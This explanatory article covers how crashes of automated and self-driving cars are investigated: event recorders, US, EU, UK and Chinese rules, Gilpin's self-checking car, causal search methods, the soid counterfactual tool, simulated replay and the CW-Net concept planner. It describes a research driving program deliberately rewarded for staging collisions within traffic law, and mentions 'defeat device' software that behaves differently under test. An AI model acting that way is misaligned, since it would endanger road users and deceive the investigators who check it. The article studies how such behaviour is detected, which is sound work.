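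The driver's statement is consistent with the data, since the system was on and he was pressing the accelerator. Either one is misleading only when quoted without the other. The preliminary data don't show why he pressed the pedal. He may have mistaken it for the brake, been ill, or meant to speed up, and a pedal sensor would register all three the same way. The final report is due 12 to 24 months after the crash.

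Something similar had happened in Texas in April 2021, when a Tesla Model S hit a tree and both people in it died. Motor1's *NTSB Issues Preliminary Report On Texas Tesla Crash That Killed 2* recalls that police had blamed Autopilot and said nobody was in the driver's seat. A fire had destroyed the car's main storage device, but investigators still had footage from the owner's home security camera, which showed him getting in behind the wheel. They also had the event data recorder, a small separate unit that saves a few seconds of basic data around a crash. The NTSB found from the recorder and the damaged steering wheel that people had occupied both front seats and that the car had reached 67 mph. If the fire had destroyed the recorder too, the police account might have gone uncorrected.

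### Austin: a question to remote staff

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 that did not involve a crash. The record includes an exchange between a robotaxi and a remote agent. An empty Waymo robotaxi approached a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The robotaxi stopped, as Texas law requires, and was the first vehicle to do so. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The robotaxi sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and, after a fourth car had gone by, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The robotaxi then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and another car followed it.

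"The car passed the bus because a remote agent gave it the wrong answer" is a short, clear and probably true explanation, but the order of events alone doesn't prove that the answer caused the car to pass. The car might have moved off anyway once enough other cars had. To find out, Waymo would have to run the same software on the same recording with the answer changed to "Yes". The preliminary report doesn't include a reason for the agent's answer either, but the agent is a person, so investigators can ask.

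The answer also covers only one morning. Texas officials had already counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In December, a month before the January incident, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that another robotaxi passed a stopped Austin school bus on 25 March. Blaming the agent in Michigan would not explain these other cases unless remote staff contributed to them too, nor would it explain why the software needed human input about a bus with flashing lights in clear daylight.

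### Written rules and trained labels

Investigators can use a good record to establish what the car detected, when, and which command followed. Their conclusions are stronger when two devices stored the same data, since a company would have to alter both to hide a change. In the Tempe crash, the Volvo's own control modules, which keep between 8 and 15 seconds of data around an impact, recorded most of the same speed and movement data as Uber's system. The NTSB compared the two and found them consistent.

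Investigators can sometimes get a reason from the record too, if the reason is a rule somebody wrote down. The software did not brake at 1.2 seconds because a programmer had put in a one-second delay, and it lost track of the woman's movement because a programmer had tied the tracking history to the label. Anyone with the timeline and a description of the design can match the two. This explanation is also faithful, because the investigator reads the same rule that the computer ran.

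Nobody can explain the labels in this way. The timeline shows that the system labeled lidar data about a woman with a bicycle as "vehicle" 4.2 seconds before impact and as "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, but not why. If a trained network produced the labels, as is usual, there was no written rule to look up. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so no error message pointed to the problem. In the Mountain View crash, the entire question was about a trained system's output, so even a precise timeline left the reason unknown.

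With newer, end-to-end systems, investigators would have even less to compare the record with, though they could still show exactly what the cameras captured and where the car went.

### What the law makes a car record

No US federal rule requires a car to record how its automation operated, whether partial or advanced, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. The NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* lists this gap among the issues in a fatal crash in Philadelphia in March 2024, when a car in partial automation mode hit a stopped vehicle. Most new American cars have an event data recorder, and federal rules set out what it must store if a manufacturer fits one. But in its Mountain View report, the NTSB found that most of these recorders don't store whether the automation was on, and it called for a standard set of data that investigators could retrieve.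 The detailed timelines of the Tempe and Mountain View crashes exist because Uber and Tesla had chosen to store the data for their own purposes.

The European Union has required event data recorders in all new cars since July 2024. For cars that can keep to a motorway lane without the driver's supervision, it also applies United Nations Regulation No. 157, which requires a second recorder. This one must store the time whenever the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. With such a recorder, police in Katy could have checked within hours whether the driver or the system was in charge. It would have been much less useful in Tempe, because it does not have to store how the software labels the objects around the car. EU rules from 2022 on fully driverless vehicles also require a record of requests to remote staff and their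 replies, the exchange that mattered in Austin.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers make recording and sharing data a condition of authorising a self-driving car. It also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents without assigning blame, which is close to the independent branch that Alan Winfield imagined in 2016. The detailed requirements depend on further regulations, and the government has been aiming to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

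China's requirements are broader. A mandatory national standard for recorders in cars with automated driving systems, GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers data on the state of the car, the operation of the driving system, the driver's actions and the surroundings. Data on the surroundings would help most with a crash like the one into the wall, where investigators need to know how the software classified the wall.

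Even a strict rule about what to record can fail if the recorder covers too short a period. An event data recorder that saves a few seconds would have captured most of the Tempe sequence, which began 5.6 seconds before impact, but not what happened on earlier mornings in Mountain View, which was the best clue to what was wrong.

### Gilpin's car that argues with itself

The report on the Uber crash in Tempe appeared 20 months later. In her MIT doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, Gilpin (2020) proposed that a car's parts should produce much of such an account while the car is driving. She had seen that different parts of a car can hold conflicting information with nothing to reconcile it, and she attributed the crash to a failure of communication between subsystems.

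She modeled her design on a human committee, whose members watch one another's work and can overrule a member who is doing it badly. The car has three parts that report: vision, lidar, and a "tactics" part that covers braking, steering and power. Vision gives labels, lidar gives a cloud of points, and the brakes give a stream of numbers, so the first step is to translate everything into simple statements with three terms, such as "object, moving, true" or "object, has size, large".

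In the second step, a reasonableness monitor, like the one she had put around object-recognition networks, checks each part's statements. It adds relevant facts from a commonsense knowledge base, applies rules for that part, and judges whether each statement is reasonable, giving the facts behind its judgment. For the vision part, one rule accepts the report of a moving object if the object is an animal. If no rule supports a report, the monitor judges it unreasonable. The system then gives that part less weight but does not ignore it, because a camera system that has confused a bicycle with a car has still detected something.

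The third step is for conflicts. A program called the synthesizer collects the verdicts and tests them against a list of priorities, in this order: the passenger's safety, the passenger's feeling of safety, comfort, and efficiency. Gilpin worked out only the first in detail. The passenger is safe if the car keeps a steady speed and direction and there is no threat. An object is a threat if it is moving, near the car and large:

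threat = moving AND near AND large

The synthesizer breaks the goal "passenger is safe" down into a tree of conditions. For example, an object counts as not a threat if at least one of "not moving", "not near" or "not large" is true. Each branch ends in a statement from one of the car's parts. Someone questioning the result can follow the tree down to the statement that supported it, or ask what the result would have been if that statement had been different. Gilpin had legal proceedings in mind, where the other side could challenge the car's account branch by branch.

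She tested the design on the Tempe crash, rebuilt in a driving simulator called CARLA. The vision part reported a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object in the same place, which its monitor labelled unreasonable. The lidar part reported a large moving object, which its monitor labelled reasonable and recommended avoiding. The tactics part reported that the car had been travelling fast and straight for ten seconds, and its monitor recommended carrying on. The synthesizer determined that the lidar's object broke the condition on threats. It output that the best option was to "veer and slow down", because the car was going too fast to stop suddenly, citing the lidar's "reasonable and strong claim".

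This is a readable answer with its evidence attached, but the test was easier than the real crash. CARLA could not simulate a person walking with a bicycle, so Gilpin adjusted the lidar data by hand and entered the changing labels herself. She also worked from the NTSB's preliminary report. In the final report's timeline, nearly all the changing labels came from lidar, which was reliable in her simulation. The real software also lost the woman's tracking history with each new label, so it could not tell that she was moving, which is one of the three conditions for a threat. If the lidar part had passed on the Uber software's interpretation of its data, the tree could have found no threat. Gilpin's own method interprets the lidar points directly and might have avoided this, but her simulation did not test that.

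The synthesizer's output is an argument for what the car should do, but investigators would want to know why the car did something else. For that they would look at the statements underlying the argument, where "vision inconsistent, lidar reports large moving object" would be an excellent lead. Gilpin also inserted errors into an existing set of driving data and reported that the car detected failures more robustly with a synthesizer than without one.

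Another of her experiments shows how this kind of account can drift. She gave a monitor the ability to learn new rules and tested it on a miniature racing car that drove past coloured cones standing in for traffic lights. The car drove each of 15 cone sequences three times. Five sequences were normal, five had a single error and five had a recurring error. The monitor learned new rules only from the recurring errors, as she intended. After red had directly followed green often enough, it stopped treating the missing yellow as a fault.

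That is sensible if the lights in some town really do work that way. But the monitor decided whether an error was harmless by crudely scoring how positive or negative the wording of its own explanation was. "I saw a yellow light and nothing good happened" scored plus 3, while the same sentence with "nothing bad happened" scored minus 3. "I saw a car run a red light" scored zero, which was high enough to become a rule. Gilpin called the method oversimplified and wanted a person to verify what it learned. Investigators would need to know which rules the monitor was using on the day of a crash, so the car would have to record those as well.

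### Working backwards from the crash

Unlike Gilpin's synthesizer, which starts from rules that she wrote in advance, a method from Khen Elimelech and colleagues at King's College London starts from the crash and searches backwards for what caused it. *Why do self-driving cars crash?*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that the method applies an idea called actual causality to software that controls a physical machine, which the team says nobody had done before. Researchers had previously tried the idea only on AI systems that classify images.

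Actual causality concerns what caused a particular event, as opposed to what tends to cause events of that type. The obvious test is whether the event would still have happened without the suspected cause. This often works, but it fails when two things go wrong together. Suppose a car brakes only when its camera and lidar both detect an obstacle, and both miss a wall. If either sensor had worked, the car would still have crashed because the other missed the wall. The test therefore wrongly implies that neither failure caused the crash.

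The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a way round this. Roughly, something counts as a cause if the outcome depends on it once certain other facts have been changed too. Hana Chockler and Halpern later turned this into a measure of responsibility. If *k* is the smallest number of other changes that must be made before the outcome depends on the suspect, then

responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

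Fixing the camera would have made the car brake only with one other change, a working lidar, so the camera's failure has a responsibility of 1/2. The same is true of the lidar's failure. If the car had needed only the camera's report to brake, the camera's failure would have had a responsibility of 1.

Finding the cause of a crash is difficult because any set of the car's many earlier observations and decisions might be responsible. With only 30 candidate events there are more than a billion possible sets, and testing one means working out what the car would have done differently. The King's College team therefore developed what it calls a responsibility-guided search, which narrows the candidates down to the events that best explain the failure. According to The Brighter Side of News, it finds an explanation with orders of magnitude less computation than a baseline algorithm. The team had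 earlier built a program that looks for rare situations in which a self-driving car would crash, and the new method explains the crashes that program finds.

Reducing the computation this much matters because an investigator can't wait years for a search to finish, but it doesn't show that the explanations are right or that an engineer could fix the fault by following one. The method also needs a long record. The researchers point out that an object the car detected miles before a crash may have started the chain of events, and a recorder that kept only the last few seconds would have lost it.

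Even with a long record, investigators need a working copy of the software that was driving, because each test in the search is meant to find out what the car would have done in different circumstances.

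## Questioning the driving software with changed scenes

Dean Pomerleau did this by hand in 1991. He was a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, training a neural network to steer a Humvee by copying his own driving. On each trip he trained it for a few minutes and then let it drive. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* recounts that this seemed to go well until the Humvee came to a bridge and suddenly swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. The trained network held no rule that he could look up, so back in the laboratory he tested it on many different images and noted how it responded. He found that it had been using the grass along the edges of the road to judge the road's direction, which is why it swerved at the bridge.

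Pomerleau found out which of the things in view mattered to the swerve by asking what the system would have done if one fact had been different (a counterfactual question). A perfect recording of the swerve would not have shown this. An investigator can answer counterfactual questions about driving software by running it again in a changed scene, as he did, or by analysing its code mathematically.

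### From crash log to formula

*'Put the Car on the Stand'* takes a mathematical approach, using a tool called soid. The investigator needs the car's log and the program that made the decision. In the paper's main example, one car's software registers another as signalling a right turn. The first car enters the intersection without the right of way, the other goes straight on, and they collide. The investigator picks the moment when the first car moved off, and the tool turns each log entry for that moment into an equation, such as "the other car's position is 1.376" or "its signal is right". Joined with "and", the equations describe the scene exactly.

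The tool then works out what the program does in this scene and in others like it. It uses symbolic execution, which means running the program with symbols in place of some of the numbers. Suppose the program contains the line "if the signal is right, go; otherwise wait", and the investigator has left the signal unspecified. Symbolic execution follows both branches and records the conditions that lead to each. The result is a single formula that links every permitted input to an output. A solver, which is a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then uses this formula to answer the investigator's question.

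An investigator can ask three kinds of question. A "did" question fixes every input at its logged value and checks what the program decided. This is less trivial than it sounds, because it can confirm that the software chose to enter the intersection and that the car did not roll in after a brake failure. "Would" and "might" questions, a distinction the researchers take from the philosopher David Lewis, concern a whole family of altered scenes. Let S be the conditions that define the family, F the exact scene in the log, P the formula for the program and A the action in question:

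would: every case that satisfies S AND NOT F AND P also satisfies A

might: at least one case satisfies S AND NOT F AND P AND A

Leaving out F keeps the actual crash from counting as an answer about alternatives. If the investigator asks whether the car would always have moved off and the answer is no, the solver returns a specific scene in which the car waits. That scene often suggests the next question. The investigator adds each answer to a list of established facts, uses it to choose another question, and decides when to stop, much as a lawyer does with a witness.

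Two restrictions keep this manageable. The investigator may change the scene at the chosen moment but not what happened before it, and the analysis stops at the car's decision, without predicting how other traffic would have reacted. The tool therefore needs no simulator. It can prove that the car would have waited, but not that waiting would have prevented the collision.

### Three programs behind one collision

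At least three kinds of program could have caused this collision. A reasonable one moves off because the other car appears to be turning, and an impatient one moves off regardless of the risk. A pathological one causes a crash whenever it can do so without openly breaking traffic law, like a fraudster staging a crash for insurance money. Otherwise, it drives on.

Asking for a reason in words would not separate the reasonable program from the pathological one. Both could truthfully report that going straight was unlikely to cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal. For the pathological program, the turn signal meant that there was nobody to hit, so it moved on. Two counterfactual questions do separate them:

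| Program | Could a different turn signal have made the car wait? | If it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling, would it have waited? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Pathological | No | Yes |

A careful driver who arrives first has no reason to wait. The pathological program waits to bait the other car into passing in front of it. If a different turn signal would have made the car wait, the investigator can skip the question about arriving first.

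To test this, the researchers trained three driving programs in a simplified simulator, using the same code but different rewards for learning by trial and error. The impatient program lost no points for a collision. The pathological one earned 500 points for a collision and only 50 for finishing its route. The tool distinguished the three using only the code and the logs.

The test differed slightly from the table: instead of asking about arriving first, the researchers let the other car's position vary over a range, with any turn signal, and asked whether the self-driving car would ever wait. The reasonable car now answered yes to this question too. This was to be expected, because the range included the original position, where a different signal already made it wait. The pathological car never waited at the original position, whatever the signal, so its yes must have come from moving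 the other car. The three patterns became yes/yes, no/no and no/yes, which still differ, but the investigator has to read both answers together to tell the cars apart.

| Question put to the tool | Paths through the code | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Did the car move off, given exactly what it logged? | 1 | about 4 seconds |
| Would it have moved off under every turn signal? | 3 | about 8 seconds |
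| The same, with an irrelevant third car nearby | 3 | about 17 seconds |
| Would it have moved off under every signal and every position in the range? | 19 | 166 to 220 seconds |

Asking instead whether the car might ever have waited took 139 to 280 seconds over the range of positions. These times are practical for an inquiry that lasts months. The jump in the last row is more worrying because it came from letting one number vary, and a camera image contains millions. The researchers left deep neural networks, the kind that interpret such images, to future work.

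The tool could explain only part of the wall crash, in which the software did not recognise a pale wall until it was 12 metres away. At 40 metres, the planner's input would have contained no wall. An investigator could add one and check whether the planner would have braked. If so, the planner was sound and perception failed. But the investigator could not use the tool to test the effect of the pale paint, because the planner received a list of objects without their colours.

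The approach has an advantage over testing a network alone because it covers the whole program, including the ordinary code around the network. Self-driving cars have plenty of such code. The researchers also trained a decision tree to estimate people's health risks and built it into a program that expected kilograms and metres but received pounds and inches. The tree and the arithmetic were both correct, but the program classed people wrongly. The tool checked whether any weight would have produced a "high risk" result and found one, which gave an investigator a lead to the faulty conversion.

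### Intention without a mind

Calling a program "reckless" or "pathological" sounds like attributing a mind to it. The researchers avoid this by taking what they call a functionalist view of intention. A court can't replay a human driver's thoughts, so it decides that someone acted on purpose if the facts are consistent with purposeful behaviour. An investigator can likewise ask whether the software's decisions, in the actual scene and in altered ones, fit the pattern of an attempt to cause harm, without having to decide whether the software has beliefs or desires.

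Intentional harm usually brings heavier legal penalties than carelessness because, in the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's words, "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". The researchers would hold the car's controller responsible rather than punish the car. The controller is the person or organisation that put the car on the road, and would answer for it roughly as an employer answers for its staff.

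The same kind of questioning can also divide blame between machines. In a second example, worked out on paper, a truck hides a pedestrian from a car. The roadside unit that manages the intersection warns the car of a cyclist instead, the same type of mistake as the changing labels in the Tempe crash. The car's own sensors identify the pedestrian correctly, but too late. The investigator asks whether the warning made the car brake and whether a warning about a pedestrian would have made it brake harder. If both answers are yes, they suggest the roadside unit was at fault, because the car braked as if for a faster-moving cyclist. If both are no, they suggest the car was at fault, because it would have ignored a correct warning too.

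Blaming the company on the basis of the car's pattern of decisions is a bigger step. A programmer who typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, and so rewarded collisions, could produce the pathological pattern without intending harm. The researchers raise this problem and leave it open. The most sensible reading is that the answers establish what the company released, which may be enough where the law does not require fault. Showing that the company intended the harm would take evidence about people, such as emails and design documents. Showing negligence would take evidence of what the company tested, and a company that never asked its own software these questions might find that hard to defend.

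The investigator also has to come up with the candidate explanations. If a bug made a car's software discard the turn signal, the answer to both questions in the first table would be no, just as it is for the impatient car. More questions could distinguish the two cars, but only if somebody thinks of the bug.

### What a court would need

Pattinson, Tekkesinoglu and colleagues (2024) worked through an imaginary UK claim in *AI evidence and the future of motor vehicle accident disputes*. A car is driving itself in the rain while its user legally reads a book. It hits a bollard ten metres before some roadworks without giving any warning. The car's manual says it cannot handle roadworks, and the insurer holds the user 80 per cent responsible. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 expects such a car to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, so the court has to find out what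 the car detected and how it responded.

UK courts generally admit any relevant evidence, and the judge decides how much weight to give it. Pattinson and colleagues compare an after-the-fact explanation of an AI decision to hearsay, a statement by someone who lacks first-hand knowledge. Such an explanation estimates how various factors influenced the decision and does not record the decision itself.

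The comparison only partly fits the answers from changed scenes. If the same software brakes for a dark wall but not for a pale one, that is an observation, and the other side's expert can repeat the test and try different walls. This makes it more like a laboratory result than hearsay. But "the car crashed because the wall was pale" is still an inference from the tests, and a judge should expect the expert who draws it to defend it.

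The court would first have to obtain the right software. Driving software changes with every update, and the version on sale by the time of the trial may no longer make the error. A transparency standard from the IEEE, an engineers' professional body, recommends that a car periodically save its network's weights, the strengths of the connections, so that investigators can rebuild the network and try to reproduce its outputs. The standard is not compulsory. Pattinson and colleagues expect manufacturers to resist disclosure, citing reasons such as commercial secrecy and the volume of data. Someone also has to show that the log and the code are genuine, which the proofs in *'Put the Car on the Stand'* assume. The paper mentions the risk of a "defeat device", software that behaves differently under test, which carmakers have used to cheat in emissions tests.

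UK courts also presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. That presumption worked badly in the Post Office scandal, when faulty software called Horizon made it look as though sub-postmasters had mismanaged or stolen money. An injured person who doubts a manufacturer's replay faces the same presumption, and the only experts who know the system may work for the manufacturer. Pattinson and colleagues discuss a rule that would presume the car at fault after any crash, so that the manufacturer, which already has the data, would have to prove otherwise. They acknowledge that this might keep some manufacturers out of the UK market. It would still put the cost of the tests on the party best able to run them.

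### Running the software again

Replay avoids the solver's problem with large networks because investigators only have to run the software, not analyse its internals. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Tesla that braked hard because its software recognised a stop sign on a roadside billboard. The paper's method looks for the cause of an accident by changing both the physical scene and the software's settings, then running the scenario again. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reviews another approach, which uses simulation to trace a driving violation to one module and the specific message that caused it.

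Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, extended the King's College London team's backward search for the causes of a crash. They noticed that engineers may want to reproduce a crash or to prevent it, and that these aims need different explanations. In their example, a simulated car steered by a neural network hits an obstacle on a crowded track. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash with everything else removed, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. An engineer who had only the first explanation might remove obstacle 3, but the car would still crash because obstacle 1 has the same effect. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents the crash, although those two alone would not cause it.

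Their search needs no access to the network's workings, but it needs many simulations. On tracks with 15 to 19 obstacles, it took between 52 and 2,305 simulations to find a set of obstacles whose removal prevented the crash. Testing every combination in order of size took 161 and 3,169 simulations in the same two cases. The obstacles stood still, and the search could only remove them. In the wall crash, the possible causes include the paint, the sun and the shadow at the kerb, which an investigator can change gradually.

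The difference between "might" and "would" therefore matters for replay too. A single run in which the car stops proves that it might have stopped under some change, but no number of runs can prove that it would have stopped for every wall darker than a certain shade, since an untested shade could be the exception. A solver can prove such a claim but works poorly on the networks that matter most. Investigators who use replay should therefore report how many scenes they tried and how they chose them.

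They also have to decide where to restart. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) recommends restarting only shortly before the failure, because an earlier restart could change the course of the whole drive. For the wall crash, that means restarting before the car came within 40 metres of the wall, since a careful driver would already have begun to slow down by then and a restart at 12 metres would test only the brakes.

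Some methods give answers that look the same with less work, because they don't run the driving software again. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a tool for self-driving heavy vehicles that ranks possible causes from the incident recording alone. The ranking is useful for deciding what to test, but the tool doesn't test the causes itself. *DriveFoundry* (2026) includes a driving model that generates text answers to questions such as whether its decision would change if the navigation directed it straight on. These answers are predictions, which a re-run could confirm or refute.

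The explanations in *A Framework for Explaining Accident Scenarios for Self-Driving Cars*, by Wahbi, Mansy and colleagues, are further removed from the car because they describe the predictions of a separate program. The researchers simulated crashes with different brake and sensor settings and trained this program to predict from the settings whether a crash would occur. They then searched for similar settings for which it predicted no crash and turned the difference into a sentence beginning "the car wouldn't have crashed if". In one example, the suggested change was to repair the brakes and shorten the obstacle detector's range from 60 to 33 metres. The repair makes sense, but a shorter range would, if anything, make a crash more likely. Nobody had rerun the simulation with the changed settings to see if the car stopped.

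### Rebuilding a real drive

Investigators of a real crash have a recording rather than a simulated world. They can feed the recorded images back into the software, but only until it acts differently than it did in the crash. If the car brakes earlier in the replay, it is no longer where the recorded camera was, and someone has to produce the images it would have captured from its new position.

*Cam2Sim* (2026) turns real camera recordings into scenes that run in the CARLA simulator. Its evaluation, on one urban drive, compared both the images and the behavior of an end-to-end driving model. In the rebuilt scene, the model behaved more like it did on the real footage than it did with ordinary simulator graphics. *RECAST* (2026) rebuilds drives from Waymo's public data so that the view responds to the car's movements for up to 16 seconds. Its tests covered nine scenes, keeping one other vehicle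 in each and removing everything else that moved.

Rebuilding a scene from footage keeps it tied to what the cameras captured but leaves gaps where they captured nothing. Waymo (2026) reported that this causes visual breakdowns when the new route strays too far from the original. Its Waymo World Model instead generates the camera and lidar data with a trained network. Engineers can use it to test whether a car could safely have driven on instead of yielding, and can change the weather or time of day with a written instruction. It would be an obvious way to raise the sun over the pale wall. However, Waymo published demonstrations without measuring how closely the generated scenes match reality, and whatever the model generates to fill the gaps is made up.

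*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows how changing a scene can mislead an inquiry. Suppose another car emerges from a side street during a recorded drive, and investigators ask what would have happened if the self-driving car had accelerated. Driving world models, networks that generate video of what comes next, usually receive only the new path and the footage from before the change. That footage doesn't show that a car is about to emerge, so the model may generate a realistic video of an empty junction. The video shows a plausible future but doesn't answer the question about that particular drive.

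They measured this in CARLA, where they could run the same world twice and compare the model's video with what would have happened. A score of 0 means that the event is missing, and 1 means that it appears as it should. In the side-street cases, two public models, Vista and DrivingWorld, scored 0.29 and 0.25. The scores rose to 0.75 and 0.74 when the researchers also used the footage recorded after the change, moving its pixels to where the camera would have been and letting the model fill in only what the footage didn't cover. The full test had 186 cases, each predicting just one second, with other road users following a script. Using a script is defensible for one second, because drivers need about that long to react, but braking takes longer. The experiment did not include Waymo's model, so whether it has the same weakness is unknown.

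The problem matters most for liability. If a manufacturer's replay omits the car from the side street, it could make accelerating look safe. Anyone presenting a generated replay in evidence should have to show that it contains everything in the original recording.

### When the simulated scene misleads

Even when a simulated scene is complete, the software may not perceive it as it did the real one. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality, and describes two ways these differences can spoil a test. A simulator that is easier to drive in than the real world creates false confidence, and one that adds problems of its own creates false alarms. In the wall crash, a simulated wall with overly crisp edges might be so easy to recognise that the software stops, and the inquiry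 wrongly clears it. Badly simulated glare might make the software miss the wall when the real glare would not have, and the inquiry wrongly blames the sun.

The same driving system can also get different results in different simulators, or in repeated runs of one simulator. Most of the studies tried to narrow the gap between simulation and reality, but only 61 reported more than one of four measures: how well the sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes matched reality. Realistic pictures are therefore weak evidence that the software will drive in the simulator as it does on the street.

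Investigators can check the simulation by replaying the crash with nothing changed. If the software again recognises the wall at about 12 metres in nearly every run, they have reason to trust what happens when they darken the wall. If the car stops comfortably, the replay hasn't reproduced the crash and they can't use it to explain what happened. When a result matters to a court or a recall, they can also check it with real paint and a real car on a closed road.

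Suppose they do all this and find that the software reliably misses pale walls in low sun. They then know how it tends to behave, which is enough to warn other operators and perhaps to order a recall, but they still don't know how it came to behave that way. The three cars in the intersection example ran the same code but behaved differently because of the rewards used in training, which the tool never examined. Pomerleau knew what roads his network had been trained on because he had done the driving it learned from. An outside investigator would have to ask the manufacturer for the training data and the reward settings, and then test whether changing them removes the fault.

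## Planners that decide through named concepts

Investigators who replay a crash with changed scenes have to guess which facts to change. Researchers at MIT and Motional, a robotaxi company, wanted to get leads from the planner itself while it drives. They rebuilt the last step of a trained planner so that it has to choose a path using concepts with names people understand, such as "Close to cyclist" or "Approaching stopped vehicle". A screen in the car shows how strongly each concept registers. The researchers described the design, which they call a concept-wrapper network (CW-Net), in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and published it in Nature on 2 September 2026.

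### How the original planner chooses

The planner in the preprint works from the perception software's description of the scene, in four steps:

1. A scene encoder, H, condenses the description into a list of numbers, h.
2. A trajectory generator, G, proposes several candidate paths, τ₁ to τₖ.
3. Another encoder, E, combines h with each candidate to produce a new list of numbers for that path.
4. A reward layer, R, turns each of these lists into one number, the reward. The more a path resembles what a human driver would do in that scene, the higher its reward should be.

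The path with the highest reward wins:

chosen path = the τᵢ with the highest R(E(h, τᵢ))

The planner learned its rewards from 80 hours of expert human driving. It used inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program takes examples of good behaviour and works out a scoring rule that ranks them highest. The design modifies one that Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip.

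With a full record from this planner, an investigator could see that the path into the wall scored higher than a path that stopped short of it, but not why, because the reward comes from a list of unnamed numbers.

### Names in the last step

CW-Net removes R and puts two new parts in its place. A concept classifier, C, turns the numbers for each path into one value per concept. A new reward layer, R′, then calculates the reward from those values and receives nothing else:

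chosen path = the τᵢ with the highest R′(C(E(h, τᵢ)))

The researchers left H, G and E unchanged and trained the two new parts together. The classifier learned to match labels for types of scene, and the reward layer learned to pick the same path as the original planner. The training data for the published version held 130 million labelled examples, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

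The change had almost no effect on driving in simulations based on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives for testing planners. CW-Net's results differed from the original planner's by less than 1 per cent on every measure. CW-Net was trained to copy the original, so this mainly shows that the training worked, and CW-Net copied the original's weaknesses too. The original was competitive with the best entries in a nuPlan contest but did slightly worse when starting from a standstill. Momchil Tomov, a Motional engineer who co-led the research, describes it as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), which also gives the 1 per cent figure.

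The classifier often identified concepts incorrectly. In the preprint's tests on scenes that it had not trained on, it found an average of 77 per cent of real cases (its recall), but on average only 23 per cent of its reports were right (its precision). If 100 scenes out of 1,000 contained a nearby cyclist and the cyclist concept performed at these average rates, the classifier would find 77 of the 100 but would also report a cyclist in about 258 scenes that had none. Errors remain in the published version, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

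### Three road tests

The researchers then put CW-Net in a real car on a closed course and a private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. In three situations, the screen contradicted the driver's explanation of what the car was doing.

In one, the car kept stopping shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone, and the driver thought the zone was the reason. The screen showed a high value for "Close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver moved the car further from the parked cars and switched self-driving back on. The value fell and the car set off. This supports the explanation on the screen, but moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else, so moving the parked cars would have been a cleaner test.

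In another case, the car stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver wrongly blamed the cone. The concept "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked just before the stop, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped at the same place. The two runs were almost identical. On a measure of the distance between curves, they were 1.12 apart in the concept's readings and 1.6 apart in the car's speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for unrelated events.

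In the last test, the driver switched on self-driving while approaching a cyclist, at whatever speed felt safe. The car stopped every time, but "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver gradually noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds.

That caution was justified. When the researchers analysed the runs afterwards, they found that the perception software had detected the cyclist but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and the car's built-in rule-based systems had overruled it. The driver knew to be careful because the screen showed a low number, but the researchers found the cause by other means. MIT News therefore gives the explanations too much credit when it says they revealed that the planner had not been set up to register cyclists.

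### What the display did for other people

To test whether other people would draw the same lessons, the researchers recreated the key events online for 120 participants. One group received the CW-Net explanation for each event, while the control group received a generic explanation so that both groups had a similar amount to take in. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken theory. Average agreement was 3.37 in the CW-Net group and 5.46 in the control group, a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind.

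The result is weaker evidence that the explanations were good. The control group had learned nothing that could have changed their minds, so the result mostly shows that people give up a theory when a screen in the car contradicts it. They might do the same if the screen were wrong, and the preprint contains some evidence that they would. The researchers dropped a fourth event from their main results because the trajectory generator, not the concept on the screen, had made the car brake. The explanation still swayed participants who saw that event.

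The Nature version has different studies. According to The Rundown, one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another analysed 99 people and compared the concept explanations with information about speed and steering, which is a better control because it also gives people real information about the car. The explanations helped people predict what the car would do, including in surprising events. But a person was driving when Motional recorded the public-road clips for the 99-person study, so the concepts were not controlling the car in them. Nobody has yet shown that the display prevents crashes.

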